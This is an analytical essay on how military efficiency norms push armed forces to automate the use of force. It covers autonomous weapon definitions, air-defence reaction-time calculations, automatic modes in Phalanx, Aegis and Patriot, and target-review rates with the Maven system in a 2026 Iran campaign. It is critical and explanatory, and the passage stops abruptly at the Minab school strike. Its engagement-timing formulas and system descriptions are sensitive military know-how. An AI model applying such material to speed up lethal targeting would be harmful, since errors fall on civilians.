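# Military efficiency norms and the pressure to automate the use of force

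## What military efficiency norms are and why they favour machines

A military efficiency norm is a standard inside an armed force that treats faster, more reliable, longer-lasting or more precise performance as the proper way to act. Because such standards apply to people and machines alike, a person who picks the target or times the shot is compared with a machine on speed, mistakes and need for sleep, and often does worse. Much of the public still expects a person to make the decision, and under many interpretations of the law, a person should.

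The Altius 600 and 700, two drones from the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups under one operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Anduril has marketed them with the operator "on the loop", meaning the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort. The drone could finish the mission without that decision, but people chose to design and run the system to require it.

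### Autonomous, automated and advisory systems

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive under which American forces develop and field autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. In this supervised mode, also known as "human on the loop", the machine engages targets by itself unless a person stops it.

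Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, provided that an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". A specific group means a particular formation of tanks, for example, rather than any tank of a certain model. In a case described by Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) relays critics' objection to the directive's 2012 version that selection was the only thing separating semi-autonomous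 from autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had barely defined it.

The word "automated" also has conflicting definitions. In basic robotics, as Bode and Huelss (2017) explain, an automated machine runs through a fixed sequence, while an autonomous machine's next action depends on what its sensors detect. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomy much more strictly, requiring a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It classed a machine that applied preset rules to sensor data as automated. No existing weapon met the British definition of autonomy, so Britain gave up little when it declared that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any.

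The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. It is arguably autonomous under the American definition, but it looks automated under the British one because it follows rules. The American definition is more useful for studying efficiency because it depends on whether a person or a machine selects the target, and even a fairly simple machine can already do that job.

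Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions for a person to approve, but do not fire weapons themselves. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the system is in every US combatant command. The weapons directive exempts systems that are not themselves weapons. A House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for decision-support systems too, including software for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

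On paper, then, a weapon is clearly distinct from an adviser, because with an adviser a person still decides. In practice, that person may exercise little judgement. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, the US Army officer Fecteau warns that operators may come to validate a model's logic when they ought to challenge it. This is one officer's judgement, and he offers no measurement for it. But if he is right, a force could reduce human decisions to a formality without ever fielding an autonomous weapon.

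### Where a person can stand in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle begins when a sensor detects a possible target. A person or program then identifies it, tracks it, ranks it against other candidates and selects it for attack. The cycle ends with the strike, or engagement, and an assessment of the damage. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, treat the steps from identification to engagement as the critical functions, to distinguish them from functions such as navigation. A drone that flies itself home has autonomy over its navigation but not over any decision about force.

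Some of the human steps are deliberately slow. A 2016 Pentagon manual spends 230 pages on how staffs should develop, validate and approve targets. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* points to the reason, which is that errors at this stage can kill civilians and damage a country's strategy. By contrast, Israel Aerospace Industries advertises a single machine, the HAROP, for the entire cycle. The HAROP is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The company says it searches for targets, identifies and attacks them, and then assesses the damage.

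Between those extremes, a person can approve, veto or be absent. The main arrangements are listed below. Several come from a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which Bode and Huelss summarise.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a specific target, then starts the attack | No strike | A remotely piloted drone |
| Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | No strike | A decision-support system |
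| The weapon finds a target and a person approves the attack | No strike | Altius, as Anduril's chief executive described it |
| The weapon selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The strike goes ahead | Altius in the "on the loop" role that Anduril has marketed |
| No person takes part after launch | The strike goes ahead | Harpy |

The middle column matters most because an operator who is exhausted, overloaded with alerts or cut off from the weapon by jamming will often do nothing. If the weapon needs the operator's approval, it waits, and the force loses time and perhaps the target. A force that moves from approval to veto gains speed because the weapon then fires unless the operator stops it.

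American targeting doctrine may be moving this way. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a web article that draws on a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026, describes a revision in which the commander supervises machine-generated recommendations and may have only seconds to veto them. The Pentagon approved the text in April but has not released it, so this account is second-hand and outsiders cannot check it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists updates to the service's own targeting publication that come from the joint one, which is evidence that a revision exists but not that it includes the veto.

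Observers can seldom tell from hardware alone which arrangement a force uses. South Korea has used a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North. With its heat and motion sensors and automatic firing system, it could in theory detect and shoot a person unaided, but Bode and Huelss write that it remains unclear how easily soldiers could switch it to do so. Just Security recounts a dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces and supply convoys without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, rejects that conclusion. Russia's V2U can reportedly complete an attack without an operator, and the description of it as an autonomous weapon comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

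### What works and what is right

Bode and Huelss define a norm as a standard of appropriateness, and in their 2018 article they distinguish two kinds. Fundamental norms, such as the protection of civilians, concern what is right or lawful, and people set and defend them in public. Procedural norms concern what is functionally suitable within an organisation, which in an army includes obeying orders, surviving, beating the enemy and doing all this efficiently.

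There are two fundamental demands on automated force. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to forgo attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep real, informed influence over each use of force, though states still dispute what it would involve. They debate this mainly at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that talks there in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and will continue until 2028.

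Bode and Huelss argue that standardised procedures can settle what a principle means, although procedures are usually assumed to serve principles. They adapt a typology of norms by Antje Wiener, who treats such procedures as more specific than fundamental norms and less open to ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss reason that because hardly anyone disputes a procedure on ethical grounds, it can define a principle without public debate. The American directive, for example, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately loose because the right level varies with the situation. If crews routinely got four seconds to veto a shot, "appropriate" would come to mean four seconds after some years.

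Following a norm of military efficiency is different from simply doing what helps a force win. An officer who automates because that is how a professional force operates may well carry on after the advantage goes, whereas one who automates for the advantage should stop.

The two kinds of norm can also agree. Keeping one's own soldiers alive is efficient, and most of the public thinks it is right. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, they would satisfy both kinds of norm on that count, though Bode and Huelss doubt that this alone would make the public accept a machine's decision over life and death. When the norms conflict, the conflict tends to show up in routine matters such as test schedules. On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered an update of the weapons directive as part of a drive to speed up military AI. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) then asked the Defense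 Secretary what would offset the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

### The claim about incentives

Bode and Huelss made the central claim in this debate in a 2017 essay. They write that greater autonomy improves a weapon's reaction time, reliability, endurance or precision. Armed forces already value these qualities, so the improvements give them "procedural incentives to remove human decision-making" from the use of force.

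A force can measure all four: seconds from detection to shot, failures per mission, hours on station, and how often or how closely a weapon hits its intended target. According to the same paper, remotely controlled aircraft do not necessarily bring the same gains. A remote weapon has to send data to a person, wait for a decision and receive a command back, as the 2018 article explains. Each transmission takes time and can be jammed by an enemy. Autonomy removes this exchange. The article also mentions the costs of supporting veterans, which machines do not incur. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent an estimated $213 billion on medical and disability payments between 2001 and 2016.

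According to the essay, human decisions disappear only "in temporally proximate terms", meaning close to the moment when force is used. People still write the software, set its parameters and send the weapon to a particular place. They make these decisions earlier, when they know less about who will be near the target.

Bode and Huelss state the four improvements as fact and supply no measurements, so their essay is weak evidence for them. Because their list uses "or", it also allows for a weapon that is faster but less accurate. They acknowledged in 2018 that people outperform machines at deliberative reasoning and at judging complex social situations. If a force scored its systems on those abilities, humans would compare fairly well, so the result depends heavily on what the force chooses to measure.

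### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the reasoning of the 2017 essay and the 2018 article runs through five steps, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. A force measures a standard. It times crews from detection to launch, for instance, and judges them and their equipment by the result. The evidence needed is documentary: requirements, test criteria, doctrine or budgets that show the force acting on the number. Some of it is public. Under the American directive most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by objects such as missiles do not. A shortage of seconds thus already earns a weapon lighter scrutiny, with air defence as the long-standing precedent.

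2. The human appears as the limiting component. To show this, someone has to break the process into stages and compare person and machine on the same task in the same conditions. Suppose a shot takes 30 seconds. If the person accounts for 20 of them, automation can cut the total by up to two thirds; if the person accounts for three, by a tenth at most, and the money would be better spent on the radio link. "Appears" is the right verb, too, because a stopwatch misses whatever the person contributes besides speed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming nuclear missiles to be false and did not pass it on. He was right, and on response time alone he would have failed.

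3. The force automates the function. Here the evidence has to concern the mode that troops use in the field, since a brochure lists only what a weapon could do. Bode, in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, counts more than 130 systems in service that can track targets autonomously, but tracking is not selection, and the same article notes that the US military has cancelled several programmes out of reluctance to hand over the decision to kill. Motive needs evidence as well. The scholar Denise Garcia has a simpler explanation, which Bode and Huelss quote: the United States pursues such weapons "because it can". Telling the two explanations apart would take cases where the technology was ready and the efficiency gain was missing.

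4. Rivals follow. It is not enough that two forces own similar weapons, because both may have bought what the market offered. The evidence must show that one force moved in response to the other. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. He named no programme. His remark is better evidence of what American officers believe about their rivals, and that belief can create pressure whether or not it is true.

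5. The practice comes to seem proper. What began as useful turns into what a responsible force does. Evidence for this has to stretch over time: repeated surveys, or official justifications that shift from "it works" to "it is right". Bode and Huelss rely on the example of drones, which became routine in American counterterrorism and which 75 per cent of American voters approved of in a 2013 poll. A single poll cannot show that the practice changed anyone's mind, since voters may have felt the same before the first strike. For autonomous weapons, whose lethal use Bode and Huelss did not yet regard as widespread in 2018, the step was a forecast.

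## Reaction time in air and missile defence

The claim that a person is the slow part of a weapon system is easiest to test in air defence, because the missile's arrival sets the deadline and the time available is simple to calculate. A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so attackers fly anti-ship missiles a few metres above the waves. The crew's time to respond starts when the missile comes over the horizon.

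### How many seconds the crew has

The greatest distance at which a radar has a clear line to a low-flying object is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and the heights of the radar and the object are in metres. Each square root, multiplied by 4.12, gives the distance from one of them to the horizon. The constant comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers enlarge by a third for this purpose because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards.

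Take a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m. The formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile 8 km out, using an interceptor that averages 800 m/s. The interceptor needs ten seconds to get there, so it has to leave ten seconds before the missile reaches that point. The time left to detect, classify and decide is

t = (d − r)/v − r/u

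where r is the intercept distance, v the missile's speed and u the interceptor's. A missile at 290 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 68 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 8 km mark, which leaves the crew 58. At 850 m/s it takes 23 seconds and leaves 13.

These inputs are illustrative, and real conditions are often worse. A radar needs several sweeps before its software has a usable track, waves clutter the radar picture, and an interceptor takes time to accelerate. If detection and tracking take five of the 13 seconds, the person has eight left.

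Suppose that four of the faster missiles appear together and one officer spends ten seconds on each in turn. The four decisions take 40 seconds, about three times the 13 seconds available. If each interceptor launches as soon as the officer decides, the first missile is intercepted about 9 km from the ship, the second at 5 km and the third at 1 km. The fourth hits the ship after about 32 seconds, before the officer has finished deciding on it. Against four of the slower missiles, the same decisions would leave 18 seconds to spare. In either case the officer would have time for a single ten-second decision about the whole group, so a raid can rule out separate judgement on each missile without ruling out human decision altogether.

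Moving the radar changes the formula's result much more than changing the crew's speed does, as the table shows for the same 5 m missile and 8 km intercept.

| Radar position | Detection distance | Time left at 290 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's mast, 20 m | 27.6 km | 58 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Taller mast, 40 m | 35.3 km | 84 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Aircraft, 3,000 m | 235 km | about 13 minutes | just over 4 minutes |

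The last row assumes that the aircraft's radar can pick out the missile at that range and that a data link carries the track to the ship. A captain can also gain time by letting the missile come closer before intercepting it. Intercepting the 850 m/s missile at 2 km gives the crew about 28 seconds to decide, but if the interceptor misses, the missile hits the ship just over two seconds later.

### What the automatic modes do

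For the shortest deadlines, American forces let the weapon run the whole sequence and give a person the means to stop it.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as their last defence. When its search radar detects an object, its computer uses the object's speed and course to work out whether it could hit the ship. A second radar then tracks the threat, and the gun opens fire once it is in range, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds so that the computer can correct the aim until the target breaks up or no longer threatens the ship. Once the captain authorises the automatic mode, a sailor sets it at a console and can then order the gun to hold fire or switch the mode off. In manual mode, the gun goes through the same steps, but the sailor must fire it. Phalanx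 has no equipment for telling friend from foe, so the crew must keep friendly aircraft off threatening courses or take the gun out of automatic mode.

Aegis connects a ship's main radar, its computers and its longer-range missiles. Before a fight, the crew enters conditions, such as a minimum speed, a maximum height and an inbound course within a certain range, and the captain approves them. The software compares every radar track with these conditions. Depending on the setting, it either recommends an engagement and waits for a person to release the missile, or launches unless a person vetoes the launch. The crew can cancel one engagement, deactivate a condition, or turn a key that disables all missile launches from the ship.

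Patriot does similar work on land. The radar detects an object, and the software uses its speed, height and path to classify it as a ballistic missile, a cruise missile or an aircraft. The software then estimates what the object threatens, ranks it against other threats and assigns a launcher. In semi-automatic mode, an officer in the control vehicle must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery launches at whatever meets its criteria unless the officer intervenes. Higher headquarters sets the rules on what the battery may engage, and the officer selects the mode within them. In air defence, "cease fire" prevents new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to keep missiles in flight from reaching their target if technically possible.

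In each system a person makes the main decision early, when choosing the conditions and switching on the mode. During the attack that person can only veto, and the value of the veto depends on how much time there is. An officer with 58 seconds can compare a track with the flight plan and ask another ship about it, but an officer with eight seconds can do little more than stop an engagement that looks obviously wrong.

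### Decision times in recent combat

Official accounts of recent fighting give a few reaction times. Commander Jeremy Robertson captained the destroyer USS Carney in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi forces fired anti-ship ballistic missiles. "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds," he told reporters (Correll, 2024, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). CBS News reports that crews on American destroyers often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon.

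Ballistic missiles arrive from high altitude, so their speed limits the crew's reaction time more than the horizon does. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put that speed at about 3,000 miles an hour in an interview transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. At that speed, a missile covers between 12 and 27 km in Robertson's nine to 20 seconds. Even a 50-mile flight would last a minute, so Robertson's figure probably covers only part of the flight, and he did not define when it starts or ends. Some of the time goes on questions that a computer can answer from the missile's path, such as "Is it inbound?", which Task & Purpose quotes. Robertson credited both his watch team and the ship's systems, but his account does not indicate how many of the seconds the people used.

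When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the crews of two American Patriot batteries expected to have about 120 seconds to respond. The figure comes from *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (Caine, 2025), in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was paying tribute to the crews, not giving a measured timeline. By his account, the crews had settled much before those two minutes began. Warnings of an attack arrived that morning, and most people left the base. Around sunset, headquarters ordered the crews to check that their batteries pointed north. Soldiers outside then turned a key that gave a lieutenant in the command vehicle control of the missiles. When the attack came, the lieutenant already knew who was likely to be firing and from which direction. Caine did not say whether the batteries were in automatic mode.

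On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile. The brief statement from CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, did not give the weapon used or the time available. According to officials cited by Lendon, the missile got within about a mile of the ship, which used Phalanx. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS downs Houthi missile dangerously close to destroyer* reports that destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At the illustrative speed of 290 m/s, a missile covers eight miles in 44 seconds and one mile in less than six. The Navy bought Phalanx, an automatic gun, for this kind of situation. But nobody has publicly explained why the ship's outer defences failed to stop the missile, so the incident does not prove that a slow human decision let it through.

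Most official reports are even less informative. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) relays the tally from USS Spruance's deployment but gives no decision times. Measuring how many seconds automation saved would require comparing an automatic engagement with a manual one under similar conditions, and none of these accounts does so.

### Drones, late detection and slow approvals

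A typical long-range attack drone is slow. One that flies at 50 m/s and 50 m above the sea would come into view from the 20 m mast at about 48 km and need almost 16 minutes to arrive. But small drones return weak radar echoes, so defenders may notice them too late to have much time to respond, or may never notice them.

In March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The base had layered defences against drones, but the Army's inquiry found that neither radar nor other defensive measures had detected this one and that "no alarm sounded before its impact" (Brook, Bynum and colleagues, 2026, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*). Without detection, neither people nor machines had any time to react, so a fully automatic gun would not have fired either. Buying sensors would do more to prevent a repeat than removing an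 operator.

The Pentagon has recently tried to save time much earlier in the process. In a directive dated 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the offices that approve counter-drone equipment to treat their own delays as operational risks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, lists the bottlenecks he had in mind, including radio frequencies, safety reviews and software approvals. Hegseth wants the software approvals to take days or weeks instead of months. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a corrected version, dated 5 November, that requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The correction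 mainly changed how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's lawyers.

The directives put an efficiency norm in writing, with a named offence and a reporting procedure. Officials who refuse or delay now have it recorded against them, while Vincent mentions no such record for those who approve something too hastily. The directives are limited evidence of pressure to automate force, though, because they concern weeks of paperwork, and Vincent reports nothing that transfers the decision to fire from a person to a machine. A quicker safety review might put an automatic weapon on a base sooner, but it would do the same for a hand-held jammer.

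The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* presents the guidance as giving base commanders the power to act decisively. Commanders have 60 days to issue local operating procedures, according to ExecutiveGov. If these procedures settle in advance who may act against a drone and by what means, they can save time during an incursion without automating anything.

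### Where seconds decide and where forces can buy more

An undated opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the decision cycle "runs at human speed" as long as a person makes the decision, and that an opponent who removes the person will be faster by orders of magnitude. The piece limits this claim to certain kinds of decision, and its figures come from cyber security. The gain is smaller in air defence, because radar sweeps and interceptor flights take the same time whether a person or a machine decides. In the 850 m/s example, the interceptor needs ten seconds even if the decision is instant.

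The argument from reaction time holds for a lone ship facing several fast, low missiles, and for a gun that engages whatever has passed the outer defences. In these cases, a few seconds separate a hit from a miss, and no crew could examine each target. The argument is weaker when attacks are spread out. Task & Purpose describes one occasion when the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one weapon every 43 minutes, although some may have arrived close together.

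Preparation can also substitute for speed. Defense One (2025) reports that Cooper described at least three occasions when a ship exchanged data with headquarters in the six to nine hours before it entered danger, and adjusted its radar and tactics. Distance also helps if a sensor covers the area in between. CBS News' *Commander rejected plans to rebase farther from Iran before deadly drone strike* cites sources who said that a commander in Kuwait decided against moving the unit farther from Iran despite warnings that the outpost was vulnerable. It is uncertain whether a move would have saved the six soldiers killed in the strike, but people had days to weigh that decision.

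On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier and narrowly missed another, because the crew mistook both jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The crew ran short of time largely because of faults that people could have fixed beforehand. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was not working and that the watch team did not know it. The data link for sharing positions had performed poorly for weeks, and the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing shift, that a helicopter landing had reduced radar coverage, and that the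 team did not understand the plan for the jets' return.

Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators judged the shootdown entirely avoidable. In its official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, too little challenge among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. An automatic mode that relied on the same wrong identification would also have fired, perhaps sooner. Delay would have had some value, because people were calling for a ceasefire that the crew ignored or did not hear. After the incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, an investment in what the crew knows rather than how fast it acts.

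Preset limits are a compromise between speed and judgement. A captain can confine the automatic mode to one sector, to the hour of an expected attack, or to objects above a certain speed. A threshold of 250 m/s, for instance, would exclude a jet that has slowed to land, but it would also exclude slow drones, which the crew would have to deal with by hand. Such limits work best when the captain knows where friendly aircraft will be, which the crew of Gettysburg did not know.

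### Defence against objects and attacks on people

Incoming missiles are unusually suitable targets for automatic engagement. Nobody is on board, and the defender can tell a good deal about what they are from their speed and course. If the defender waits too long, a ship's crew may die. The Pentagon's lighter review for supervised defensive weapons is based on cases like this.

A radar track may be an aircraft with people aboard. The crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot crews destroyed two friendly jets in 2003. Interceptors can also hurt people on the ground. Early on 9 March 2026 an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood at the time. It attributes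 most of the damage to the interceptor exploding at low altitude, partly because its investigation found no debris from an Iranian drone. A safe automatic mode would therefore need to limit where its missiles may fly as well as what they may hit.

Attacks on people usually lack the conditions that make seconds matter in missile defence. A man's walking speed does not show whether he is a soldier, and unlike a missile, he can surrender. The attacker normally chooses when to strike and can often wait for a better look. An attacker who waits may lose an opportunity, but the officer on the ship could lose the ship. Soldiers already under fire may have as little time as that officer, but they still cannot use a radar track to identify whom they would be shooting.

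## The tempo of target selection

A staff that plans air strikes often sets its own deadlines, unlike a ship's captain under missile attack. Armed forces measure the minutes from a sensor's first detection to the shot, and they count the targets they strike each day. A faster missile barely shortens the time to the shot if analysts need six hours to confirm what the sensor saw, and it doesn't raise the daily count if the list of approved targets runs out. A force that wants to improve these measures therefore needs the people who find, check and approve targets to work faster.

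### Minutes per target

If n reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day and T targets need review, each target gets at most

m = 1,440 n / T

minutes, since a day has 1,440 of them. Five reviewers have 7,200 minutes between them. At 1,000 targets a day they can give each one 7.2 minutes, and at 5,000 they can give each one 1.4.

The actual review time per target is shorter, because the formula assumes that reviewers never pause and that one person per target is enough. If two people must check each target separately, the time available for each check falls from 7.2 minutes to 3.6. If the staff rejects half of the candidates it reviews, it must review twice as many to fill the same list.

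A commander who wants 5,000 targets a day, each reviewed for 7.2 minutes, needs 25 reviewers on duty at all hours, or at least 75 people on eight-hour shifts. Shortening the review reduces the number of people needed without lowering the daily total, since a wrongly approved target counts towards that total just as a correct one does.

### What Maven takes in, ranks and hands over

The best documented decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The version at Central Command (CENTCOM) drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. These sources can include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals.

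Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can then have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. For a chosen target, the software proposes units that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks a unit, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Once damage reports arrive, the software can produce a new list within minutes.

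Language models became part of this process in late 2024, when Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude to the system. They summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS cites Katrina Manson's book on Maven, in which an unnamed official credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS gives no error rate with either figure.

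The person at the end of the process receives a labelled object, a location, a rank and a suggested weapon, but still chooses the target and orders the strike. Much of the work Maven removes is clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staffs used to spread this work over eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. He cited no time study in the interview, but even if his figures were far off, most of the delay did not come from human judgement.

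### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed participants and watched one development session. She reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. This is a hundredfold saving in staff, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports it as a saving in time.

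The comparison is dated and was always rough. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, where a wrong identification kills nobody. Probasco does not give the performance measure or the number of targets the cell got wrong. The cell's 20 people also depended on others outside the room, including engineers from at least 21 companies.

Her account is stronger evidence of what the Army chose to measure. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the developers by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. C4ISRNET reported that by 2024 soldiers could pass a target digitally in under a minute. Army leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision if 20 people work separately without a break.

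In 2025 the US Air Force ran the DASH trials, in which software and human crews proposed plans for the same combat problems. A general involved in the programme said that the software took about eight seconds and the crews about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were workable. According to the Air Force's summary of the second trial, the software produced 30 times as many options as the crews, with a similar error rate. The Air Force reported that in the third trial 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the crews' plans, which took about 19 minutes on average. That comparison favours the software because it sets the best program against ordinary crews.

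Even so, the speed gap is too large to dismiss. Its effect on the whole process depends on who checks the plans. If software offers ten plans and an officer needs two minutes to judge each, judging them takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write their own. The officer can save time only by reading fewer plans or reading them less carefully.

### The count in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Officials reported its progress largely by the number of targets struck. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. Central Command claimed more than 5,000 in ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. In the fourth week, Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, announced that his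 forces had hit the 10,000th target "just hours ago", Israel National News reported. The White House put the total after 38 days at more than 13,000, according to Klare.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Minutes per target with five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| First 10 days | 5,000 | 500 | 14.4 |
| First 26 days | 10,000 | 385 | 19 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 21 |

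The figure of five reviewers is an assumption, because the officials who announced these totals did not say how many people checked the targets. The pace fell to about 310 targets a day between days 10 and 26, and 250 a day after that. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, they were busiest at the start.

However, the first day's total owed a good deal to older work. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command has compiled its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but it does not give the earlier figure or say how much of the increase came from the software rather than the list.

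Accounts of Maven's contribution also vary. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, sources told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and in order of importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the suggestions at roughly 1,000 on the first day. CSIS writes only that Maven helped to strike that many. Helping to strike a target doesn't necessarily mean suggesting it, since software can match an aircraft to a target that an analyst selected ten years ago.

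DefenseScoop reported Cooper as saying that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI turned processes that had taken hours or days into seconds. A Pentagon official gave a similar assurance in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Both parts of Cooper's statement can be true. Once everything before the decision takes seconds, the decision is the slowest step left, so the pressure to go faster shifts to it.

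Stanley told a conference that his biggest fear was whether the Pentagon could "keep up" in computing power, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). The Pentagon told the same outlet that peak daily use of Maven had risen by 4,425 per cent, to about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The Pentagon published no comparable figure for mistakes, but Stanley said that his office was diligently testing its algorithms and that he wanted people and machines to catch each other's errors.

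### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab, beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian state media said the strike killed 168 people, most of them children. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that within weeks more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether the military used Maven to identify the school.

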